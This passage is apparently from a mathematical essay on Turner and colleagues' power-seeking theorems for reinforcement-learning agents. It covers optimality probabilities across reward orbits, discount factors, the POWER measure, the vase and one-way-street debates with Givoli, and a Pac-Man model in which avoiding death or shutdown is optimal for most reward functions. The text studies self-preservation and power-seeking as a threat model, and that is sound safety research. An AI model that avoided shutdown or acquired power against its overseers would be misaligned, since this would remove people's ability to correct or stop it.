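If the ghost's reward and the cherry's reward are independent draws from the same X, swapping them doesn't change their joint distribution. The same is true of any rearrangement of IID rewards, so an IID distribution's orbit has only one member. At least half the distributions in every orbit make right at least as likely to be optimal as left, so every IID distribution must do so. This also holds when rewards are not independent, provided that rearranging them among states leaves the distribution unchanged.

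Shuffling also connects the definitions. If we start with one reward function and shuffle its rewards over the states at random, an action's optimality probability is the fraction of the orbit in which it is optimal. Drawing IID rewards for a maze is equivalent to drawing a list of numbers and then shuffling them over the states, so an IID optimality probability is an average of these fractions over many orbits.

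In the small maze, these fractions depend on the reward values. The rewards 1, 0.6, 0 and 0 can be assigned to its four states in twelve ways, and at γ = 0.9 right is optimal in eight of them and left in four. With 1, 0.95, 0 and 0, right is optimal in seven and left in five. The assignment that changes gives 1 to room B and 0.95 to game over. Left is now optimal there because discounting for the delay in reaching room B takes away more than the 0.05 difference between the two rewards. Averaged over all uniform draws, left is optimal in 35% of assignments, as calculated above.

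An orbit result is stronger than a result for one IID distribution because it must hold for each orbit separately. Suppose left leads to one final state, while right leads to one of two other final states with equal probability. The expected reward for going right is the average of those two states' rewards.

- If one of the three states has reward 1 and the others 0, right wins the vote by 2 to 1.
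- If two of them have reward 1 and the third 0, left wins by 2 to 1.

Different orbits favour different actions, so it is not true that most reward functions favour right or that most favour left. Under an IID distribution, which action is more likely to be optimal depends on X. If each state has reward 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, right is optimal with probability 90.1% and left with probability 82.9%, counting ties for both. If the probability of a 1 is 0.9 instead, the two figures swap.

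### What equal counting assumes

With the orbit definition, we don't need to choose a distribution over the infinite space of reward functions. A majority claim must hold in every orbit, so we never have to weigh one orbit against another. Such a claim is also meaningful when we know exactly which reward function an agent has, because we can still say that most rearrangements of that function would favour another action.

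Within each orbit, however, every arrangement counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. For example, a reward for eating dots gives related screens related scores, while most of its rearrangements assign those scores to screens without any pattern. In his essay, Turner notes that designers often define rewards using features such as the number of dots left, and that a rearranged reward function may be impossible to express with those features.

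A reader of the essay suggested that the argument treats every state as about equally likely to contain value. Turner replied that he was claiming only that the vast majority of the variants of every objective favour keeping options open in the situations his theorems cover, and that he made no claim about which variants people would specify. Thorstad objects that we want to know what will happen given the choices that human designers make, and a count that gives every arrangement the same weight leaves those choices out.

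## How the discount factor changes the answer

At γ = 0.9, going right in the small maze is optimal for 65% of uniformly drawn reward functions. The share falls towards 50% as γ approaches 0 and rises towards two thirds as γ approaches 1. Turner's simple example, in which an agent can take candy now or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug, shows why.

### The candy-or-wait game

Taking candy leads straight to a terminal state. Waiting leads to a state where the agent chooses between chocolate and the hug, which are both terminal. Rewards are again IID and uniform between 0 and 1.

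Let C be the reward of candy, W the reward of the waiting state, and M the larger of the rewards of chocolate and hugging. An agent that takes candy collects C at every step from then on, which is worth C/(1 − γ). An agent that waits collects W once and then M at every later step, which is worth W + γM/(1 − γ). After multiplying both by 1 − γ, we find that waiting is optimal when

(1 − γ)W + γM ≥ C.

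Because C is uniform, the probability that waiting is optimal is the average of the left-hand side, as in the small maze. W averages 1/2 and M averages 2/3, so

P(waiting is optimal) = (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

This makes waiting optimal for 50% of reward functions at γ = 0, 58.3% at γ = 0.5, 65% at γ = 0.9 and 66.5% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0 the agent compares only the two states it can reach in one step, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward. Near γ = 1 nearly all the return comes from the final state, and the agent can reach two of the three final states only by waiting. The small maze follows the same formula, because its room A is worth (1 − γ)a plus γ times the larger of a and b.

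The rise from one half to two thirds is a net change, because reward functions switch in both directions. If candy is worth 0.9, the waiting state 0.2 and the better of the last two states 1, candy is optimal below γ = 0.875 and waiting is optimal above it. If candy is worth 0.7, the waiting state 0.9 and the better of the last two states 0.5, waiting is optimal below γ = 0.5 and candy is optimal above it. As γ rises from 0 to 1, a quarter of all reward functions switch from candy to waiting, and a twelfth switch from waiting to candy.

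The discount factor affects how many reward functions favour each policy, but not which policies can be optimal. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any γ strictly between 0 and 1, one can construct a second reward function that has the same optimal policies at a different γ in that range as the first has at the original γ. For example, if hugging has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0, waiting is optimal at γ = 0.9. Their construction for γ = 0.1 assigns 7.2 to the start, 8 to the waiting state, 9 to hugging and 0 to the rest. An agent that discounts this heavily would hardly wait for the hug alone, but the waiting state has a high reward of its own.

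### When the choices are far away

In Turner's game the agent has to wait only one step before it can choose. Suppose instead that it must walk down a corridor of d states, without stopping, before it chooses among n final states. The alternative is still to enter a terminal state at once. This extension does not come from Turner, but the calculation is the same. The corridor receives a total weight of 1 − γᵈ and the final state a weight of γᵈ. The best of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so entering the corridor is optimal with probability

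(1 − γᵈ)/2 + γᵈ · n/(n + 1).

With d = 1 and n = 2 this is the candy-or-wait formula. With 1,000 final states it gives:

| Corridor length | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 67.4% | 95.1% | 99.4% |
| 100 steps | 50.0% | 68.3% | 95.1% |
| 1,000 steps | 50.0% | 50.0% | 68.3% |

As γ approaches 1, all nine figures approach 99.9%. A discount factor of 0.99 is very close to 1 if the agent's choices are ten steps away, but not if they are a thousand steps away. The figures depend mainly on the ratio of d to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. Entering the corridor is optimal at least 90% of the time only if d is less than about 0.22/(1 − γ), so a corridor of 100 steps requires a γ of about 0.998.

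Adding final states barely makes up for the distance. At d = 100 and γ = 0.99, going from 1,000 final states to a million raises the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the corridor still has 63% of the weight.

Discounting can also reverse which of two actions is favoured. Turner gives the example of two roommates, one of whom chooses today's ice cream shop while the other chooses where they will live next year. The first has more control over the near future and the second over the distant future. Suppose that left leads through one state to a choice of two final states, while right leads through two states to a choice of three. Near γ = 1, right is optimal for three fifths of reward functions, because three of the five final states are on that side. At γ = 0.2 it is optimal for only about 47%, because an agent that goes left reaches the better of its two final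 states at the second step, when an agent that goes right is still passing through a state it did not choose.

### Two examples in the far-sighted limit

Turner's best-known figures are for agents that discount so little that only the final state matters. One comes from a small grid world in Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, where the agent earns a reward for reaching a particular square and its optimal policy avoids another square it can't escape.

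Turner asks how many other reward functions make it optimal to avoid the trap. The grid has eleven states, and in his version the agent can stay in any of them. With IID rewards, a far-sighted agent goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there. The trap has the highest reward with probability 1/11, so optimal policies avoid it for 10/11 of reward functions, or about 91%.

In his 2019 paper, Turner adds that if the agent would otherwise be forced into the trap, preventive action is optimal for the same 10/11 of reward functions, however complicated that action is. This depends on taking the limit as γ approaches 1. If prevention took 100 steps before the agent could choose among the other ten states, the corridor formula would give only about 65% at γ = 0.99.

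His other example uses the rules of tic-tac-toe, but with random rewards for positions instead of a reward for winning. A fixed opponent replies automatically to each move, and once the game ends, the agent stays in the final position forever. In one position the agent has six moves. Five of them end the game immediately, each in a different final position, and the sixth lets the agent choose among five other final positions. The agent can therefore reach ten final positions in total. For a far-sighted agent, the sixth move is optimal with probability 50%, and each of the others with probability 10%.

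At γ = 0, all six moves would be equally likely to be optimal, at about 17% each. In the far-sighted limit, the move that prolongs the game is five times as likely to be optimal as each alternative, but no more likely than all five combined. The claim that most reward functions favour continuing is therefore true here only when we compare moves one at a time.

### A counterexample with skewed rewards

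With uniform rewards, waiting is at least as likely to be optimal as candy at every γ. Turner gives a counterexample showing that the action that leaves more choices open does not have the advantage under every IID distribution.

The agent stands at a crossroads. Going up takes it to a glade, where it stays forever. Going right takes it to an oasis and then to a rock, where it chooses between the mountains and a house and stays in whichever it picks. It can't turn back. Each reward is drawn independently from a distribution between 0 and 1 in which the probability of a reward of at most x is x², so high rewards are more common than low ones. Turner reports that at γ = 0.12, the probability that going up is optimal is about 91%.

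His formula does not give this figure. It makes going up optimal when the glade's reward is at least

Z = (1 − γ)·oasis + γ(1 − γ)·rock + γ²·(the better of mountains and house).

For a given Z, the glade's reward is below Z with probability Z², so going up is optimal with probability 1 minus the average of Z². At γ = 0.12, the three weights in Z are 0.88, 0.1056 and 0.0144, and the average of Z² is 0.491, so going up is optimal with a probability of about 51%.

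No other discount factor would bring the result near 91%. A single draw from this distribution has an average of 2/3, and the larger of two draws has an average of 4/5, so the average of Z is at least 2/3. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the average of Z² is at least 4/9, and going up is optimal at most 5/9 of the time, or about 56%.

Changing the reward distribution doesn't help either. If the glade has a lower reward than each of the oasis, the rock and the better of the last two states, going right is certainly better. With continuous IID rewards this happens 30% of the time, so the probability that going up is optimal can't exceed 70%.

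The counterexample still holds, but by a much smaller margin than Turner reported. Going up is optimal more often than going right for every γ from just above 0 to about 0.43, and its probability of being optimal peaks at 51.1% near γ = 0.21. With uniform rewards, going right is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ²/6, so going up is never optimal more often.

Turner attributes the difference to the skew. The glade's reward is a single draw, and most single draws from this distribution are fairly high. The reward for going right is a weighted average of several draws, and an occasional low one pulls it down.

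### Three meanings of "far-sighted"

So far "near γ = 1" has stood for three different conditions:

- A policy is *average-optimal* if it maximises long-run average reward. This is the case written γ = 1.
- It is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1.
- It can also be optimal at one fixed γ below 1, such as 0.99.

An average-optimal policy may waste any finite amount of time. Suppose candy and hugging both have reward 1 in the candy-or-wait game, and the other states have reward 0. Both first moves lead to a long-run average of 1, so both are average-optimal. But waiting delays the reward by one step, so candy is strictly better at every γ below 1 and is the only Blackwell-optimal first move.

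Turner and colleagues' main published theorem about far-sighted agents, which covers Pac-Man, applies to average-optimal policies. An earlier version of their paper made the same claim for Blackwell-optimal policies and extended strict inequalities to discount factors close enough to 1. The final version leaves the connection between average optimality and discount factors near 1 to future work. Turner thought the Blackwell version was also true and needed only a little more work to prove.

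Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal. As γ approaches 1, a policy's return multiplied by 1 − γ approaches its long-run average reward, so a policy with a lower average than another also has a lower return once γ is close enough to 1. Therefore, if dying is not average-optimal under some reward function, it is not Blackwell-optimal either.

Average-optimal and Blackwell-optimal policies can lead the agent to different long-run outcomes only if those outcomes tie for the highest average reward. Under a continuous distribution of rewards, the probability of such a tie is zero. So for these distributions, if average-optimal policies lead to a particular set of outcomes for most reward functions, Blackwell-optimal policies do too.

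For single reward functions, ties can matter. Give five of the six states at the crossroads a reward of 1 and the remaining state a reward of 0. This reward function has an orbit of six members, and they vote as follows:

| State with reward 0 | Long-run average | Any γ strictly between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Glade | Right | Right |
| Oasis | Tie | Up |
| Rock | Tie | Up |
| Crossroads, mountains or house (three members) | Tie | Tie |

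Under the average criterion, right is better than up for one reward function in this orbit, and up is better for none. At every γ below 1, and therefore under Blackwell optimality, up is better for two and right for one. So the Blackwell version of the claim is false if "most" has to hold in every orbit, even though two of the three final states are on the right.

### Why no single discount factor is high enough

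For any one reward function, the set of optimal policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues use an older result that the better of two courses of action can change at most 2|S| + 1 times as γ varies, in an environment with |S| states. Because there are finitely many courses of action, the set of optimal policies can change only finitely many times before γ reaches 1.

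That last switch can happen at a γ arbitrarily close to 1, so no γ below 1 is past the last switch for every reward function. If candy has reward 0.999, hugging 1 and the other states 0, candy is optimal until γ reaches 0.999. Raising candy's reward to 0.999999 moves the switch to γ = 0.999999.

Under a fixed distribution, reward functions whose optimal first move still changes between γ and 1 become rare as γ approaches 1. In the candy-or-wait game with uniform rewards, their share is (1 − γ)/3, or 3.3% at γ = 0.9 and 0.33% at γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues prove that this share shrinks to zero in every finite environment and for every distribution. So if one action has a strictly higher optimality probability than another in the Blackwell limit, it also does at every γ above some threshold, which depends on the environment and the distribution.

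At the crossroads, the discount factor can change which action is optimal for most arrangements of the same rewards. The rewards 1, 0.999999, 0.999998, 0.999997, 0.999996 and 0 can be arranged over the six states in 720 ways. All the rewards are different, so no two final states tie, and right is Blackwell-optimal in 480 arrangements and up in 240. But at γ = 0.999, up is optimal in 400 and right in 320. The five high rewards are so close together that passing through the state with reward 0 loses more discounted reward than a slightly better final state adds.

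Even with IID rewards, γ may have to be extremely close to 1 before going right is more likely to be optimal than going up. For example, each state's reward could be 1 − 10⁻ᵏ, with k drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1,000. Rewards then fall short of 1 by very different amounts, and the shortfall along a route is almost entirely due to its lowest-reward state. The route to the right passes through more states, so it is more likely to include one with a low reward. Going up is optimal with a probability of about 70% even at γ = 0.999. That probability approaches one third as γ approaches 1, as it must with continuous IID rewards, but going right only becomes more likely to be optimal when 1 − γ is below about 10⁻²⁸⁰.

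## When one action is optimal for more reward functions than another

At the crossroads, finding which action is optimal for most reward functions required a separate calculation for each discount factor and each distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues prove three results that settle some of these comparisons from the layout of the environment alone. Proposition 6.9 holds at every discount factor but requires a very exact symmetry. Theorem 6.13 and corollary 6.14 require less, but they cover only agents that maximise long-run average reward.

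### The left-or-right graph

Turner and colleagues' running example extends the two-part graph used earlier to illustrate dominated courses, in which the agent can stay in the upper state on the right but not in the one on the left. The full graph has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or shut down, and shutdown is terminal. Going left or right leads to an entrance, from which the agent moves to the lower or upper state on that side. It can never return to the start or an entrance.

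These are the courses available once the agent has passed an entrance:

| Course | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| To the lower state, then stay | Yes | Yes |
| To the lower state, then alternate | Yes | Yes |
| To the upper state, then down and stay | Yes | Yes |
| To the upper state, then alternate | Yes | Yes |
| To the upper state, then stay | No | Yes |
| To the lower state, then up and stay | No | Yes |

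Everything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right, with the same timing. Proposition 6.9 states what this implies for reward functions.

### Proposition 6.9: one action's options contain a copy of the other's

F(a) is the set of visit distributions from state s under all policies that take action a in s. F(a) *contains a copy* of F(b) if some relabelling φ of the states turns every member of F(b) into a member of F(a). φ must swap some states in pairs and leave the rest unchanged. In the graph, φ swaps the two entrances, the two lower states and the two upper states.

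The proposition has two conditions:

- F(a) contains a copy of F(b).
- From s, the agent can reach the states that lie behind a and b only by taking a or b, or an action with the same transition probabilities as one of them.

If both hold, then for every γ from 0 to 1,

P(a is optimal at s) ≥most P(b is optimal at s).

The sign ≥most means that, within any orbit, b is optimal for no more reward functions than the other action is. At γ = 0 and γ = 1, "optimal" means optimal in the limit as the discount factor approaches that value.

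A tie would satisfy this inequality, so the proposition adds a condition that rules one out. If F(a) also has a non-dominated member outside the copy, the reverse inequality fails at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Action a is then also strictly more likely to be optimal than b under every continuous, bounded IID distribution.

Going right meets all these conditions when we compare it with going left. The copy exists, the agent can enter each side only through its own action, and going to the upper-right state and staying there is a non-dominated course with no counterpart on the left.

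A short proof for this graph uses the same swap as before. Take a reward function that makes left better than right, and use φ to swap the rewards of the two sides. Each course on the left now earns what its counterpart on the right used to earn, so the best of them earns no more than right's old value. Each old course on the left has a counterpart on the right that now earns the same amount, so right is worth at least left's old value. In symbols,

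new left ≤ old right < old left ≤ new right.

Right is now better than left. The value of shutting down has not changed, because φ leaves that state alone, so if left was at least as good as shutting down before the swap, right is now at least as good too. The proposition needs its second condition because if some other action also led into the two rooms, the swap could raise that action's value above both left and right.

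Suppose, for example, that only the upper-left state has a reward, of 1, and that γ = 0.9. The agent can visit that state at most every other step, so going left is worth γ²/(1 − γ²) = 4.26, and going right is worth 0. The swap moves the reward to the upper-right state. The agent can stay there, so going right is worth γ²/(1 − γ) = 8.1, and going left is worth 0.

Proposition 6.9 does not rank shutting down against going left. An agent that shuts down reaches its final state in one step, whereas an agent that goes left must first pass through an entrance where it can't stay. No relabelling can turn the one course into the other. Thorstad claims that the proposition makes left at least as good as shutdown for most reward functions at every discount factor, but this is false. Give seven of the eight states a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0:

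- If the 0 is on the left entrance or the lower-left state, shutting down is optimal and going left is not, because every course on the left visits both of these states.
- If the 0 is on shutdown, going left is optimal and shutting down is not.
- In the other five cases, both are optimal.

Shutdown therefore wins the vote in this orbit by 2 to 1, at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

### Theorem 6.13: larger sets of long-run outcomes

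An agent that maximises average reward doesn't care what it passes through on the way, so the entrances stop mattering. Theorem 6.13 compares recurrent state distributions (RSDs) in place of whole courses. Let D and D′ be two sets of RSDs that the agent can bring about from s. The theorem assumes that

- D contains a copy of D′, and
- no member of D or D′ shares a state with any non-dominated RSD outside the two sets.

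Then, for average-optimal policies,

P(ending in D is optimal) ≥most P(ending in D′ is optimal).

As before, the reverse inequality fails if D has a non-dominated member outside the copy.

This theorem does rank shutdown, because the long-run outcomes on the right contain a copy of those on the left, which contain a copy of the single shutdown outcome. With uniform IID rewards, the best long-run outcome is on the right for 47.1% of reward functions, on the left for 29.4%, and at shutdown for 23.5%.

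The condition about shared states matters even when comparing shutting down with staying in the lower-left state, each of which keeps the agent in a single state for ever. Suppose we ignore the right side and distribute rewards of 3, 2 and 0 over shutdown, the lower-left state and the upper-left state. Of the six arrangements, shutting down is best in three, staying in the lower-left state in two, and alternating between the two left states in one. Staying and alternating share the lower-left state, so a swap that gives that state a better reward also benefits alternating, which can then be best. If D includes both staying and alternating, the condition holds and there is a 3–3 tie.

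### Corollary 6.14: no single resting place tends to be the final one

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to 1-cycles, the states in which an agent can stay for ever. Suppose that from s the agent can, with certainty, reach and stay in either of two different states, x and y. Then, for average-optimal policies,

P(ending anywhere other than x is optimal) ≥most P(staying in x is optimal).

If the agent can also reach and stay in a third state, the reverse inequality fails.

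The proof swaps the rewards of two states, x and y. Suppose that under a reward function R, staying in x has a higher average reward than every other long-run outcome, so R(x) is greater than R(y). After the swap, staying in y earns R(x) at every step, while staying in x earns only R(y), so some outcome other than staying in x is optimal. As in the Pac-Man game with three endings, each reward function in an orbit for which ending in x is optimal thus has its own partner for which ending elsewhere is optimal, so ending in x can't be optimal for more of the orbit than ending elsewhere.

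For the claim about a third state z, consider the reward functions that give 1 to one state and 0 to all others. Only the one that rewards x favours staying in x. At least two, those that reward y and z, favour ending elsewhere, so more reward functions in this orbit favour leaving x than staying.

The corollary concerns only where the agent stays. In Turner and colleagues' example of a robot that can idle in the middle of a room, an average-optimal robot tends not to idle there for ever, but it may well cross that spot on its way to another. An agent that enters a terminal state, however, stays there, so if ending elsewhere is optimal for most reward functions, never entering that state is too. Turner and colleagues derive their claims about shutdown and about death in Pac-Man from this.

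### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues start from a philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value V*(s, γ) of a state measures how well an agent can do from that state under a given reward function. Averaging this value over a distribution of reward functions measures how well the agent can do from there in general.

This average has two defects. It includes the reward of s itself, which the agent collects whatever it does next, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues subtract the reward of s and rescale the rest:

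POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

POWER is thus the average reward per step that an optimal agent expects from the next step onwards, with later steps counting for less. For three states in the left-or-right graph, uniform IID rewards give:

| State | POWER | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| Lower-left | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.588 |
| Lower-right | 2/3 | 0.667 |

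After shutdown, the agent receives the same reward forever. That reward is a single uniform draw between 0 and 1, so it averages 1/2. From the lower-right state, the agent can move to whichever of two states has the larger reward and stay there, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. From the lower-left state, it can also get the larger reward on the next step, but if that reward is in the upper state, it has to come back down on the step after. Averaged over all draws, its reward is therefore 2/3 on odd steps and 1/2 on even steps.

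No state's POWER can exceed the expected highest reward in the environment. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there. With n states and uniform rewards, the maximum is n/(n + 1). Turner and colleagues also prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A step that a far-sighted agent can immediately reverse therefore barely changes its POWER.

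An action *seeks more POWER* than another if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high. Which action seeks more POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only possible reward function gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state, shutdown has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. Turner and colleagues therefore state their results about POWER in terms of orbits too. If F(a) contains a copy of F(b), and the agent can't return to s after taking b, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as b in the vote within every orbit. So going right tends to be optimal and to seek more POWER than going left.

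The definition of POWER assumes an agent that always finds the optimal policy. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but Turner and colleagues observe that it would be odd to say you have the power to win. In their example, one state leads to two final states that are easy to find. Another leads to three, but only one is easy to find, and each of the other two is reached by just one of an astronomical number of actions. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the first state has a POWER of 2/3 and the second 3/4. For an agent that hasn't discovered the two hidden actions, the second state is worth only 1/2. Turner and colleagues propose a second version of POWER for such agents, which replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows.

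POWER also involves no other agents. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek it to be in the best position to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

### POWER and empowerment

Information-theoretic empowerment is an older measure of an agent's control over its environment that does not use rewards. It is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of actions can convey about the state n steps later. In a deterministic environment, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after n steps. Starting from either the lower-left or the lower-right state, the agent could be in either of two states after any number of steps. Both starting states therefore have an empowerment of 1 bit, even though the agent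 can stay in the upper state only on the right. Turner and colleagues raise similar objections with their own graphs, including one in which a state's empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never converges as n grows.

They suggest that measuring information about whole trajectories might solve these problems. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a measure of this kind. Over three steps, the agent can follow eight different trajectories from the lower-right state and five from the lower-left, so their empowerment is 3 bits and about 2.3 bits. But this version still does not account for goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant trying to maximise a person's empowerment may choose a control panel that gives the person vast influence over things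 irrelevant to every goal they might have, rather than one that lets them achieve all of those goals. POWER avoids this mistake if the distribution of reward functions reflects those goals, because options that have no value under any of the reward functions add nothing to POWER.

### POWER on gridworlds

Researchers outside Turner's team later computed POWER on grids where an agent could move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it was at each step. They drew each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then found the optimal policy for each draw by value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states it leads to. They averaged over many draws to get each cell's POWER.

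On a three-by-three grid, POWER was highest in the centre. In a maze, with γ = 0.01, it was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and cells of the same type had roughly equal POWER. The maze results follow from the definition, because when γ is near 0, only the next state's reward matters much. An agent that can choose among n cells, including its own, has POWER close to n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 at a junction with three exits.

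At γ = 0.99, the highest POWER values were instead in a few cells near the centre of the maze. Two junctions had about the same POWER for the short-sighted agent, but the far-sighted agent had more at the junction within seven steps of every cell than at the one at least ten steps from the bottom-right cell. On an irregular grid of 220 cells, POWER also shifted from depending on a cell's local position to depending on its global position.

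They concluded that a longer planning horizon concentrates POWER in fewer places, and suggested that far-sighted agents might compete for them. But the differences in POWER between these places are small. Moves on the grid are reversible, so neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The colours on the maps run from the lowest to the highest value at each discount factor, which can make small differences look large. In the limit as γ approaches 1, all cells have the same POWER, because the agent can get from any cell to any other.

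The POWER of the lower-left state falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as the discount factor γ goes from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote that POWER always rises with γ, which is true on their grids, where the agent can always stay put, but not in general.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

An action can lead to more POWER than another and still be optimal for fewer reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniform rewards and γ = 1. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going northeast leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, but going north is optimal for 1/3 of reward functions and going northeast for 2/3.

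A simple layout produces these numbers. In the north state, the agent can stay or go on to the northeast state. From the northeast state, it can settle in either of two places but can't go back north. The agent can therefore reach three final places from the north state and two from the northeast state, which accounts for the POWER of 3/4 and 2/3. But going north wastes a step unless the north state is the best of the three, so the agent should go there only a third of the time.

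POWER is higher in the north because it depends on the size of gains and losses. When the north state is the best place, going there raises the long-run reward per step by 1/4 on average. When it isn't, the agent loses only one step, which hardly matters when γ is close to 1. Optimality probability depends only on how often each action is best.

Here γ = 1 again means the limit as γ approaches 1. For an agent that maximises average reward, a wasted step does not lower the average, so going north is optimal for every reward function, and going northeast is optimal for 2/3 of them.

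### The one-way street

Ofer Givoli, who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper and its earlier versions, pressed this point in an online exchange with Turner. His example is a car on a one-way street. There are five states in a row. In each of the first four, the car can stay or drive on to the next, and the last is equivalent to being shut down. With uniform IID rewards and γ close to 1, the figures are:

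| Position | Final states within reach | POWER | Driving on is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | – |

Every move forward reduces the car's POWER. But in each of the first three positions, driving on is optimal for most reward functions, because the best remaining place is probably further ahead. Givoli wanted to know which condition the street fails to meet, since the paper's abstract seemed to imply that optimal policies would seek power in such environments. He did not claim that the example refutes a theorem.

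Turner replied that the example supported his view. From the first position, average-optimal policies end up in one of the first four states for 4/5 of reward functions, and at the end of the street for 1/5. Stopping before the end is optimal for most reward functions, even though taking the next step towards it is also optimal for most.

### Which environments the theorems cover

More broadly, Givoli complained that the paper never describes in simple terms the environments its main claim applies to, or explains why they are worth proving things about. He counted about 19 non-trivial definitions. He also objected that self-preservation is the only generally useful goal the paper deals with. An early version had a theorem about acquiring resources, but the later one has only a conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate them.

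Turner defended the theory as useful, saying he could apply it to almost any new environment he thought of. He agreed, however, that the paper should have stated the general principle, which he then gave. Suppose an agent maximises average reward and faces two actions. If the long-run outcomes that one action can lead to are similar to some of those the other can lead to, and the two sets of outcomes do not overlap, the action with more outcomes tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. In the published version, Turner and colleagues call this a fork in the road and consider such forks reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

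The one-way street has no such fork. After staying in its first position, the car can still drive on, so it can reach the four states ahead whichever action it takes first. The detour example fails in the same way, because the agent can also reach the northeast state's two final places by going north. Theorem 6.13 and corollary 6.14 describe where average-optimal agents tend to end up. They constrain a particular move only if the outcomes it can lead to are separate from those the alternatives can lead to.

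Givoli also pointed out that "similar" is a demanding condition. Every number in one RSD has to match a number in the other. A match is easy to find when each outcome is a single state with weight 1, but random transitions spread the weight over many states in irregular proportions, as they would in a Pac-Man game with randomly moving ghosts. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner argues that environments with almost the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems, since a small change in the available visit distributions should change optimality probabilities only slightly. He sketches this argument for uniformly distributed rewards but does not prove it.

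### The vase

Turner and Givoli also disagreed about a robot that moves through a room containing a vase. Turner and colleagues use proposition 6.9 to suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it strictly reduces the robot's options.

Givoli answered with a swap of his own. He paired each state in which the vase is intact with the same state in which it is broken, and swapped their rewards. Every reward function under which keeping the vase is better then becomes one under which breaking it is better, and ties remain ties, so he saw no majority for keeping it. Turner clarified that he meant only that most optimal policies would not break the vase *at once*. A robot with an intact vase can do everything a robot with a broken one can, and can also break the vase later. Givoli thought his swap refuted this claim as well. Turner objected that one can't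 just exchange two sets of states when the claim has to hold at every discount factor, and they did not reach agreement.

Whether Turner's narrower claim holds depends on what the robot can gain by breaking the vase later. Suppose the robot is carrying the vase into a room and can drop it either on the way in or once inside. There are two final states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken, and dropping it at once is optimal whenever the broken state has the higher reward. With continuous IID rewards, that is half the time at every γ. Proposition 6.9 applies, but only as a tie, with each initial action optimal equally often. Dropping the vase later gives a weighted average of the returns from dropping it at once and never dropping it, so it is never better than both.

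Now add a second room beyond the first. The robot may stop in either room, and it may drop the vase on the way into either, though it can't go back. Dropping the vase late is now sometimes the single best course, for instance when the two highest rewards are for having the vase broken in the second room and intact in the first. With continuous IID rewards and γ close to 1, there are three cases:

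- Half the time, the best final state has an intact vase, so the robot should not drop it.
- A quarter of the time, the best final state is the first room with a broken vase, so the robot should drop it at once.
- A quarter of the time, the best final state is the second room with a broken vase. The robot should then drop the vase at once only if the first room has a higher reward with the vase broken than with it intact, which is true in half of these cases.

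Not dropping the vase immediately is therefore optimal for 5/8 of reward functions, as Turner argued. But for half of all reward functions, the optimal policy still breaks the vase eventually, as Givoli's swap implies.

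## The Pac-Man case worked through

Turner told Givoli that he had concentrated on survival because Pac-Man can do nothing once he is dead, whereas a robot that has broken a vase can still move around the room. What a dead player can do never overlaps with what a living one can do, so survival automatically meets the requirement of separate outcomes.

### The model

In the arcade game, Pac-Man has to eat 244 dots to clear a level while four ghosts hunt him through a maze.

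As before, the state is the whole screen plus any hidden numbers that affect what happens next. The screen includes the score counter, which carries no reward in this model. *The Pac-Man Dossier* (Pittman, 2015) describes several of the hidden numbers, based on the game's program code. A timer switches the ghosts between chasing Pac-Man and retreating to the corners, and counters determine when they leave their pen. The number of states is still finite because the machine has less than two kilobytes of working memory.

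The actions are the four directions of the joystick, and one step lasts a sixtieth of a second, the time between two frames. The game's program supplies the transition function. The model adds two assumptions about death:

- Pac-Man is on his last life. If he had another, dying would only send him and the ghosts back to their starting positions, and he could play on.
- After the last death, the final screen stays for ever. A real machine goes on to the next player.

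In Turner and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, the game-over state shows the final configuration, so dying in different places, or with different dots left, leads to different terminal states. Otherwise there might be only one game-over state, and the argument below needs at least two.

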